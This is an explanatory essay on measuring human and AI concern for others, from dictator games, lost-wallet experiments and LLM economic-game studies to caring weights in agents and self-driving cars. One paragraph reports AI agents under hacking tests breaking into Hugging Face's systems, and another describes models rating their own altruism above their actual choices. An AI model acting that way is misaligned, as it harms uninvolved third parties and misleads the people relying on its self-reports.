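In one experiment, 199 people read about a dictator game and rated each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to anyone who had given it the most common rating in their session. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still does best by giving the rating they expect most others to give. The answers therefore show the perceived norm rather than each person's own moral judgement.

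In principle, participants could also match each other by all giving every action the same rating. But they couldn't talk to each other, and a shared sense of what is proper is the most obvious thing to coordinate on.

Krupka and Weber scored the ratings from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). In the standard version, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In a second version, both started with $5 and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both versions allowed the same final divisions.

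| Dictator ends with / recipient ends with | Average rating, standard version | Average rating, version with taking |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The equal split, which corresponds to a caring weight of 1 under the logarithmic formula, got the highest rating in both versions. Participants rated giving more than half as less appropriate. They disagreed most about giving everything away, which 43% rated very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate in the standard version.

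Other students then played the two versions for real money. In the standard version, 52 dictators gave $2.46 on average, which implies a weight of 0.33, about a third of the weight implied by the perceived norm. In the version with taking, 54 dictators left the recipient with $3.11 on average, which implies a weight of 0.45. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% did in the version with taking.

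To explain the difference, Krupka and Weber assume that a dictator cares about money and about acting appropriately:

$$u = \beta\pi + \gamma N$$

Here $\pi$ is the dictator's own payoff, $N$ is the rating of the action, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the dictator cares about each. Based on their real choices in the two versions, dictators would give up an estimated $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Those ratings are 2 points apart, so each point is worth $2.83.

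In the standard version, an equal split costs the dictator $5 compared with keeping everything and raises the rating by 1.67 points, worth $4.73, so it is slightly worse than keeping everything. In the version with taking, it also costs $5 but raises the rating by 1.83 points, worth $5.18, so it is slightly better. Real dictators vary around this average, so some choose each option in both versions, but more choose the equal split in the version with taking.

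The same approach helps explain why some dictators paid a dollar to leave the game before the recipient heard about it. Krupka and Weber's participants rated the acceptability of leaving quietly with $10 at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for staying and keeping $10. If leaving with $9 is about as acceptable as leaving with $10, the gain in acceptability from leaving is worth about $2 to the dictator, more than the dollar it costs. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, letting dictators leave for free cut average sharing by about half.

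Krupka and Weber think the amount people will pay to act appropriately is fairly stable, at around $5. They estimated $5.68 from Lazear and colleagues' data, but only $2.67 from List's experiment. The norm does not seem to depend much on whom researchers ask. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game gave similar ratings.

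The recipient's payoff doesn't appear in Krupka and Weber's formula. If the formula is right, the weight of 0.33 measures how closely people follow a sharing norm in one situation, and it will change whenever the norm does. An agent with a fixed $w$ of 0.33 would treat the two versions of the game alike, because the final payoffs are the same.

### Do laboratory measures predict behaviour elsewhere?

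Someone who gives generously in a dictator game might not be generous outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared people's choices in several such games with their behaviour in real situations and with what they said they had done in the past. People's choices in the games explained both poorly.

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) also reviews earlier comparisons of behaviour in games with behaviour outside them. Only 39.7% of the correlations in that review were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which means that behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it.

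Part of the reason may be that both measures are noisy. If $r$ is the correlation we would find with perfect measurements, the correlation we actually observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. In Frei and colleagues' panel, the two-year stability of dictator game choices was 0.45. If we take that as the reliability of both the game and a single good deed outside the laboratory, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of only 0.45, and the observed 0.14 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.31. Noise can thus explain some of the weakness, but probably not all of it.

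Altruism may also not be a single trait. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how much people cared about a stranger's shocks and how willing they were to work for a stranger's reward, although both tasks took place in the laboratory.

#### Making the game more like the street

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a dictator game predicts real donations better when it resembles the real situation. Participants played one or two of four games. A few days later they returned for unrelated tasks, and the researchers then paid them €15 in small notes and coins. As they left across a university square, a woman collecting for a charity asked whether they would like to contribute. They did not know she was part of the study, and about half gave nothing.

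| Game | Average gift, out of about €5 | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dictator game with another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| Recipient is a charity | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| Charity, and participants earn the money first | €1.34 | 0.58 |
| Charity, earned money, and a collector asks in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

The last game predicted donations far better than the standard one, but it was nearly the same as the meeting in the square. In both, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a similar charity in almost the same words. A few weeks later, the researchers emailed the participants a link to volunteering opportunities and recorded who followed it up. Adding realistic details to the games did not improve predictions of interest in volunteering. The details seem to have made the game a better measure of giving to street collectors, but not of altruism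 in general.

For a designer, this suggests measuring the weight in situations close to the agent's work. For a delivery robot, choices about whether to wait for a pedestrian would probably be a better guide than choices about splitting cash.

#### Misdirected letters

Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, looked for a field test with the same stakes as the laboratory game. Students in Cologne first played a double-blind dictator game with €10. Four to five weeks later, 27 of them who lived alone found a letter at home that seemed misdelivered. It contained €10 and a note from a grandmother congratulating her grandchild on good grades.

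Fourteen of the 27 forwarded the letter with the money still in it. They had given €3.36 on average in the dictator game, compared with €1.62 for those who kept the letter. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence from this study alone is weak. But Franzen and Pointner found the same pattern in a second study, in which the letters arrived two years after the game.

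Franzen and Pointner also list several earlier comparisons with correlations above the average of 0.14. Benz and Meier found correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 between students' gifts in a classroom experiment and their donations to university funds, but Franzen and Pointner note that the two situations were very similar and that students could have guessed the purpose. Gurven and Winking, however, found no relation between game behaviour and everyday food sharing among indigenous people in Bolivia.

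The letters also show how much the weight people appear to put on others can change between settings. A linear chooser who finds a stranger's €10 sends it back only if $w$ is at least 1, or slightly higher if posting it is any trouble. About half of the students returned the money. In the laboratory, the students had given an average of €2.51 out of €10, and a third had given nothing. The obvious difference is that the money in the letter already belonged to somebody else.

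#### Averages and individuals

The average measured in a laboratory can be accurate even if individuals' behaviour there correlates only weakly with their behaviour elsewhere. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, gave misdirected letters containing €10 to students in a laboratory, to other citizens in a laboratory and at home, and to randomly chosen households that didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Franzen and Pointner, roughly half of the letters came back in every group.

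Which result matters depends on whose concern for others the agent is meant to copy. If the agent follows the population average, only that average has to carry over from the laboratory, and Stoop's letter experiment suggests that it can when the situation stays the same. If a personal assistant copies its user, individual differences have to carry over as well. With a correlation of 0.14, a user's choices in a short test would predict very little about how considerate they are in daily life.

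#### Lost wallets

The largest field test of this kind is *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at places such as banks, hotels and post offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, saying they had found them on the street. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Most also held a key, and some held the equivalent of about $13. The researchers counted how many employees contacted the owner.

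Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum of about $94, the rate was 46% without money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Neither members of the public nor professional economists predicted this increase. Members of the public expected the rate to fall from 73% without money to 65% with the smaller sum and 55% with the larger one. Like most people in the Pain versus Gain survey, they got the direction of the effect wrong.

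A caring weight below 1 can't explain this result. Suppose that a wallet holds $M$ dollars, that the other contents are worth $d$ to the owner, and that returning it takes effort worth $e$. A linear chooser returns it if

$$w(M + d) > M + e$$

Each extra dollar adds $w$ to the left side and 1 to the right, so more money makes returning the wallet more attractive only if $w$ is above 1. Most dictators behave as though the weight they put on a stranger's money is well below 1. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it contains more money, and that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. They also found that employees were more likely to return a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner, so concern for the owner seems to play a part.

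## AI models given the same tests

Researchers have given large language models many of the same tests. The model reads the rules of a game as text and writes its decision. Most models divide money almost evenly, which makes them look more generous than the average person in the dictator game, who gives 28%. It is less clear whether these choices show how much weight a model would give a bystander while working on a task.

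### Near-even splits

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. A language model's answer can change with the wording and from one run to the next, so the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each one ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit (one was kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message).

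Most models tended to split the money equally in every setting. When they departed from an equal split, they usually gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama did so often. Qwen, by contrast, kept more for itself. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* reports similar variety in the ultimatum game. Some choices maximised profit, some resembled human ones, and others formed a separate "altruistic" group with high shares for the other player.

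Some models were much more consistent than others. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split in every setting. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. It also gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The system prompts of the DeepSeek and Grok assistants made several other companies' models more generous. A business that writes a system prompt for its agent could therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats strangers.

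In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that anyone can download, including Gemma 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2, Mistral Small 3.2 and, in a few of the exercises, Llama 4. Most of these also offered close to half. When Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion to the choices, the models' estimated dislike of unequal outcomes was stronger than is typical in human experiments.

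Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in much more detail in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They gave it $100 to divide under three prompts, one of which described it as a "generous" decision maker and another as a "selfish" one. The last column uses the logarithmic conversion from the dictator game.

| Prompt | Average share given | Implied $w$ (logarithmic) |
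|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46.4% | 0.87 |
| "Generous" | 49.1% | 0.96 |
| "Selfish" | 22.1% | 0.28 |

(These are averages over the answers that the model might have given. The researchers took the ten likeliest next words, kept those that were possible amounts, and weighted each amount by its probability.)

Calling the model generous barely changed its giving, while calling it selfish cut the gift by more than half. Even when called generous, the model gave no more than half of the total on average, so it seems to treat an equal split as what generosity requires.

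### The features behind the choice

Because the generous and selfish prompts differ by only one word, any difference in the model's internal activity must come from that word. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for the parts of the model that produce the choice.

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers, and the state of each layer is a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers took the difference between the two prompts at the last word:

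$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{generous}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{selfish}}$$

This list mixes many signals together. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large stock. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and often corresponds to a recognisable idea. The score

$$A_i = \boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

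measures how much of the difference between the prompts lies along that direction. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with eight reworded pairs of prompts, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and discarded every feature whose score changed sign. They kept the 2,048 strongest of the rest, out of more than eight million features in the model. Some of these make the model more likely to write words such as "zero" and "minimal", and others favour "split" and "equal".

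To test whether features that differ between the prompts affect the gift, the researchers ran the generous prompt while overwriting the chosen features with their values from the selfish prompt. This lowered giving, and the reverse swap raised it. Most of the effect came from 328 features that are relatively more active when the model works through problems in several steps, such as school mathematics. Overwriting these alone lowered the gift under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Overwriting 328 other candidate features chosen at random lowered it by 0.6 points.

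Zhang and colleagues then combined the features that had mattered into one "steering vector" $\mathbf{f}$ and added it to the model's state under the neutral prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{f}$$

With a positive $\alpha$ the model moved towards an equal split, and with a negative $\alpha$ towards giving nothing. The same vector also worked in games that weren't used to build it. In the trust game, an investor sends money that grows on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with $\alpha = 1$ and 2.8% with $\alpha = -1$. Positive steering also raised contributions to a shared pot, and it raised gifts whether a unit was worth four times as much to the recipient or a quarter as much.

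The researchers applied the vector to three short arithmetic puzzles to check that it didn't simply make the model write larger numbers, and the answers hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the puzzles, unlike the dictator game, have correct answers, so the model's answers to them may have been harder to shift with any vector.

The vector probably represents a norm of splitting things evenly more than concern for the other person, so adjusting $\alpha$ doesn't seem equivalent to adjusting the caring weight. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the lowest offer that the model would accept. Rejecting an offer also takes money from the other player, so a responder who cared more about that player would accept lower offers. A responder who insisted on a fair division would demand more.

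The unsteered model's choices are also hard to explain with one weight. It gave 46.4% to a stranger who could return nothing, but invested only 16.4% when the money would grow and some of it might come back. A wish for equal payoffs could explain part of the drop, because a smaller transfer equalises them when the money grows.

Cook and colleagues also reliably made models keep more for themselves by directly changing the models' internal states, so the result isn't limited to one model. But Zhang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They also acknowledge that their features may capture only part of what produces the choice.

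### Choices and self-descriptions

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) first ran a pilot in which models could choose a selfish, balanced or generous option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so he removed it and tested 24 models on 17 dilemmas, three times each. One dilemma was whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move, and another was whether to split $10 evenly with an anonymous person or keep it all.

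The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the models tested chose the option that favoured other people 65.6% of the time. Mistral Nemo did so least often, at 47.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often, at 85.4%.

The models also rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage as $(5.65 - 1)/6 = 77.5\%$. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than 5 percentage points higher than the share of generous choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and generous choices in 56% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% but chose generously in 62% of cases.

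The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them only resembles the human gap between what people say and what they do. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 expresses fairly strong agreement with statements about altruism, not a prediction that the model will choose the generous option in 77.5% of dilemmas. The gap would have been wider with harder dilemmas and might have vanished with easier ones.

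The ranking of models is more informative, since they all faced the same questions. The correlation between self-ratings and choices was 0.36, but with only 24 models the true value could plausibly be from about zero to 0.66. Andric also had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and concern for others. All the models linked the positive words with concern for others, but the strength of the link did not significantly predict their choices. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's description of itself and has to observe what it chooses.

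Andric's most important caveat is that the prompts asked the models to advise a friend. He used this framing to avoid the cautious stock answers that models learn in training, but he points out that it had the models recommending altruism to somebody else. In one dilemma, a stranger is drowning, and the friend can swim out or wait for help. Advice to wait counts as selfish, even though it may reflect concern for the friend's safety.

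The framing partly suits the question about agents, because an agent also decides how much of another person's time or money to spend on strangers. But giving advice is different from acting, and the dilemmas don't yield a caring weight because they were not designed to vary, step by step, how much the helper gives up. Andric also notes that the dilemmas reflect Western ideas of altruism and that custom system prompts might change the results.

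### Human slider scores in a sequential game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves more like a person if it first receives that person's answers to the social value orientation slider. The study used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5.

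The models played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Whoever stops takes three quarters of a pot that grows at every step.

| Step | Who decides | Payoffs if they stop (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 / 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 / 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 / 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 / 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 / 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 / 180 |
| Nobody stops | | 140 / 140 or 0 / 0 |

In one version the players share the final pot equally if nobody stops, and in the other they get nothing. At step 6 of the version with a shared ending, B can give up 40 points so that A gains 80. A linear chooser passes if $w$ is above 0.5. Without any human profile, GPT-5.1 always passed in this version, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from step 3 onwards. Read as linear choosers, the two models fall on opposite sides of 0.5. (B might also pass to reward A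 for passing earlier, so the comparison with a dictator game isn't exact.)

Saponara and colleagues then gave each model a real participant's six slider choices, score and category, and instructed it to act accordingly. They repeated this for each of the 56 answer patterns in their human data and weighted the results by how common each pattern was. The models' average distance from human behaviour fell by 36% in the version with a shared ending and by 25% in the other. Models given more prosocial profiles generally stopped less often. According to the researchers' fitted curve, the chance of stopping at step 3 of the shared-ending version was 70% for a score of 8° and 35% for a score of 37°.

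But the imitation was often poor. In the version that ends with nothing, only two of the models came closer to the human results than a player who tossed a coin at every step would have. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to the human results in the version with a shared ending, although it had a less than 23% chance of answering every question in a test of the rules correctly. It may have connected the word "prosocial" with passing without working out the payoffs. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned slider angles to models in a game about maintaining a shared settlement on Mars, and models with higher angles spent more on its upkeep. Both studies show that a model can act out a level of concern described in the prompt, whatever it would do without the prompt.

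Researchers have also had models answer the slider questions for themselves. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), earlier tests mostly put models in the prosocial range. Saponara and colleagues tested eight models, whose average scores lay between 8° and 37°, two of the most common human scores. Random answers also average within that range, so such a score is only weak evidence that a model has any preference.

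The models' scores also changed when the researchers merely reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the researchers asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. A model's slider score showed no relation to how it played the centipede game. The study covers only models that can answer without step-by-step reasoning and that provide the probabilities of their answers. It includes no Claude or Gemini models.

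### What the scores measure

A model in a dictator game loses nothing by sharing, because it has no money before or after the game, whatever it answers. Its answers are most like the choices people make when the money is hypothetical, and those choices can badly overstate how kind people are.

Models' answers also resemble what people approve of more than what people do, since most models choose the equal split that Krupka and Weber's participants rated highest. The dictator game may therefore reveal the stated norm a model has learned from human writing and from training that rewards agreeable answers. Cook and colleagues likewise suggest that models may give up a better payoff for an answer that looks fair or helpful.

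The objection that hypothetical answers are poor evidence of behaviour may apply less to models than to people. A person answers a hypothetical question first and acts later, and temptation can come in between. A model's action is text, just as its answer is. If a developer connected the model to a bank account, the same words that divide imaginary money could divide real money. The answer would then be good evidence of the model's behaviour in that exact situation, but not in situations the model can distinguish from it.

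Models have also been trained on literature about these games. Cook and colleagues found references to economic experiments in the reasoning some models wrote before answering. A model that recognises the dictator game can repeat ideas about fairness from its training data, much as an economics student might repeat what they have read. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) suggest the same explanation for some human-like results in the ultimatum game.

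When Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game, for instance as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. We would expect this if their fairness depended on recognising the game. But the disguise also hid that another person would benefit, and even a very considerate agent has no reason to share in an ordinary currency exchange. A better test would make clear that another person would benefit and change everything else about the story.

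A model that gives less when the prompt includes the word "selfish" is following an instruction, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves without one. It does show that whoever writes the prompt can lower the weight the model gives to others. The effects of changes that contain no instruction, such as writing "BTC" for "Bitcoin" or reversing the options on the slider, are stronger evidence against a stable weight.

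Emotion can also affect how much a model gives. Tak and colleagues induced sadness in versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal state. Both methods raised giving in the dictator game among the models that reason before answering. Sadness also makes people give more in some experiments, but a designer would be unlikely to want an agent's concern for bystanders to depend on the emotional tone of the text it reads.

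Human giving also changes with the design of the experiment, as List showed by letting players in the dictator game take money, so instability alone doesn't make models different from people. But a model that gives as much as people do on average may still behave differently from them. Ma compared several families of models in *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (2024) and found that their similarity to people depended on the model and the prompt, without any clear pattern.

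### From games to tasks

If the scores reflect something lasting about a model, they should predict what it does in a longer task. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, filled a simulated city with 225 copies of a model, spread over nine neighbourhoods. An agent's satisfaction was highest in a half-full neighbourhood, and higher in one slightly too full than in one slightly too empty. An agent could therefore gain by leaving an emptier neighbourhood while making the city as a whole worse off. Each agent had instructions to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's, but could choose how much weight to give each.

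The o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B agents mostly acted in their own interest, but became more altruistic once they could read and post on a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models put the city's interests ahead of their own. These results partly agree with the simpler tests. Qwen2.5 7B was also the most self-interested model in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the generous option in 77% of Andric's dilemmas. The tests may therefore rank models usefully even if the scores themselves mean little. But two matches are weak evidence, and the slider scores did not predict how models played the centipede game.

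A model can also look self-interested once a game gives it a goal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified the reasoning of GPT-4o mini and o4-mini as they drew on a shared resource in groups with unequal power. In some conditions, all of their reasoning was individualistic, and GPT-4o mini wrote about taking $72 of the remaining $78 to maximise its payoff. The game rewarded high payoffs, so the models may have treated maximising payoffs as their task.

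The same thing could happen when an agent works for a principal. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. An ordinary dictator game is unlikely to reveal this tendency because it gives the agent no task that concern for others could interfere with. A more relevant test would give the agent a task it can't fully complete without harming a bystander, and vary how much of the task it must give up to avoid the harm.

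The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the studies covers the models that the leading developers released in the summer and autumn of 2026. The contrast between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 is a reason not to assume that the older scores apply to those models.

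## Putting a human weight into an agent

A designer can put a human weight into an agent's reward and work out what the agent will do. Nearly every weight researchers have measured leads to the same action in some decisions, but in others the action depends on the exact weight or on how the designer applies it to several people at once.

### Two agents and one key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their caring coefficients in a simulated workshop where two agents each have to build a box and leave. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, but there is only one key. The acting agent learns by trial and error, while the other follows fixed rules and, if the key is missing, waits where the acting agent could return it.

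The coefficient on the acting agent's own reward is 1, so the coefficient on the other agent's reward is the caring weight $w$. Depending on $w$, the acting agent does best with one of three policies.

| What the acting agent does | Its own points | Other agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

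(If the acting agent leaves with the key, the other agent can never finish its box, which accounts for 100 of the 123 points it loses.)

To find where the best policy changes, we compare the weighted totals. Returning the key is better than leaving with it if

$$-25 - 33w > -24 - 123w$$

which simplifies to $90w > 1$, so $w$ must be above 1/90, or about 0.011. The acting agent gives up one point and the other agent gains 90. Letting the other agent go first is better than returning the key afterwards if

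$$-33 - 25w > -25 - 33w$$

which simplifies to $8w > 8$, so $w$ must be above 1.

An agent with a weight of 0.4, from the average dictator game, returns the key on its way out. An agent with the 0.42 from the slider example does the same, as would one with a weight of 0.1 or 0.9. An agent with a weight of 2, as in the studies where people paid to spare strangers electric shocks, lets the other agent go first. It loses eight more points so that the other agent can save eight, which leaves the total unchanged and wastes its principal's time. But that weight came from choices about pain, so a designer has little reason to apply it to a delay.

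The agent leaves with the key only if its weight is very close to zero or negative. A personal assistant could end up with a weight of 0 if it took its weight from a user who gave nothing in a dictator game. It would then leave the other agent stranded to save a single point, even though the user would probably return the key.

### When the exact number matters

If the agent loses $c$ points by helping and the other person gains $b$ points, the agent helps when the weight $w$ is above $c/b$. Most of the weights measured with money lie between about 0.1 and 1, so the choice among them matters only when $c/b$ is in that range.

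If returning the key cost the agent 36 points instead of one, the threshold would be 36/90, or 0.4. An agent with a weight of 0.42 would return the key, and one with the 0.33 from Krupka and Weber's standard dictator game would not. Both would return it if doing so cost less than 9 points, and neither would if it cost more than 90.

Even in this range, a small error in $w$ does little harm. If the right weight is 0.42, the agent with a weight of 0.33 is wrong to keep the key, but this loses only $0.42 \times 90 - 36 = 1.8$ points. A large error can do much more harm. If the right weight is 1, an agent with a weight of 0.4 will refuse to spend 40 points to save the other agent 90, which loses 50 points. Designers should therefore worry more about whether the weight should be 0.4 or 1 than about whether it should be 0.4 or 0.42.

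Weights above 1 can lead to wasteful help. In another version of the workshop, the second agent arrives after the first has left, and the first can leave extra wood and a spare hammer at the factory. When Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised the coefficient far enough, the first agent left them even though the second could have fetched the materials with no more effort. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of the coefficient. We would expect this from the formula, because an agent with $w = 1$ maximises the combined reward.

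Too much concern for one bystander can also harm another. In the garden example, the acting agent cares about the third walker as much as about itself. When its weight on the gardener, $w$, is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third walker to take the longer path. If that path takes four extra steps, as in the earlier calculation, the two walkers lose a total of 54 points and the fence saves the gardener 20. The agent builds the fence only if $20w > 54$, which requires $w$ to be above 2.7. None of the average weights from human experiments is that high.

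### Self-driving cars

Engineers were already putting such weights into machines in the form of SVO angles. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, designed a self-driving car that estimates other drivers' angles and plans with an angle of its own. For two cars, the quantity that car 1 maximises is

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2$$

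where $r_1$ is its own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's and $\varphi_1$ is its angle. If we divide by $\cos(\varphi_1)$, the weight on the other driver's reward becomes $\tan(\varphi_1)$. The tangent was only a convention for converting people's slider scores, but here it is exactly the caring weight, because the angle is a setting in the formula. An angle of 0° gives a weight of 0, and an angle of 45° gives a weight of 1.

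The researchers first learned the reward functions from recordings of human driving by finding rewards that would explain what the drivers did. The car then predicts how a nearby driver would move at each possible angle and picks the angle that best matches the driver's actual path. Finally, it plans everyone's movements together so that each car's plan is the best response to the others' plans.

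They tested the predictions on 92 merges from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted positions, relative to the simplest method.

| How the method models other drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| As obstacles that stay in their lane | 1.00 |
| As selfish drivers who respond to each other | 0.947 |
| With the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
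| With angles estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

The estimated angles reduced the error by 25% compared with the simplest method and by about 20% compared with the model of selfish drivers. Because the error is squared, the 25% reduction means that the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13%.

The best predictions used angles that changed within seconds. In one merge, a driver seemed selfish at first, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers around them. The angle seems to describe a driver's behaviour in a particular manoeuvre at least as much as a lasting trait, so a slider score might not predict the angle well.

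Schwarting and colleagues let a user choose their car's angle, or let it change with the situation, rather than setting it to a human average. The car might become more competitive during a merge, for example. It also has to satisfy separate safety constraints, so it doesn't rely on concern for others to avoid a crash. The researchers mainly want the car to be predictable. They cite an analysis of incidents in California in which human drivers rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes, in many cases because it did something they did not expect.

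#### Later work on driving

Some newer systems use the angle similarly. *SocialTraj* (2025) gives each vehicle an angle to help predict its path, but assumes that the angle stays constant during a short interaction. *Learn2Drive* (2025) uses an angle between 0° and 90° to weigh an automated car's own performance against the needs of the human drivers around it, and trains a neural network to choose the car's acceleration.

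Other researchers have questioned whether driving fits the formula. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it is hard to assign to either $r_1$ or $r_2$. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own. It also argues that because drivers don't know where another driver is trying to go, they can realistically care only about the parts of that driver's reward they can infer, such as safety and comfort.

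The best angle may also depend on the other party. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses angles to describe the players in a game where a vehicle and a pedestrian want to cross each other's path. At 0° a player insists on going first, and at 90° a player always gives way. Under the AI player's instructions, the two angles should add up to about 90°. If both players keep giving way, the AI player should speed up and cross, as long as it can avoid a collision, and if both are pushing ahead late in the game, it should slow down. An AI player with its angle fixed at a human average would not adjust in this way.

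But coordinating well with someone is different from caring about them. In this game, the pedestrian loses 150 points in a collision and the vehicle loses 100, and the instructions allow the vehicle to be more assertive because of this difference. An agent with a positive caring weight would instead treat the pedestrian's greater loss as a reason to be more cautious.

### Learning agents with target angles

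McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave SVO angles to groups of learning agents, but used the angle differently. Each agent compares the average reward of the others, $\bar{r}_{-i}$, with its own reward, $r_i$, and calculates

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

It then maximises

$$U_i = r_i - \lambda\,|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta|$$

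where $\theta_{\text{target}}$ is the angle the researchers give it and $\lambda$ sets how much it minds missing the target. (They write $w$ for $\lambda$, but it isn't a caring weight.)

The same angle therefore means different things in the two designs. In Schwarting and colleagues' formula, a car with an angle of 45° maximises the total reward, whereas in this one, an agent with a target of 45° aims for equal rewards. If it has 10 points and the others average 10, it is on target. If the others' average rises to 20 while its own reward stays at 10, $\theta$ rises to 63° and the agent's utility falls. The same change would raise the utility of an agent with a caring weight of 1.

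McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five and earned a point for each apple they collected. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never grows back once an agent takes the last one. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns no points. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. In the table, an equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

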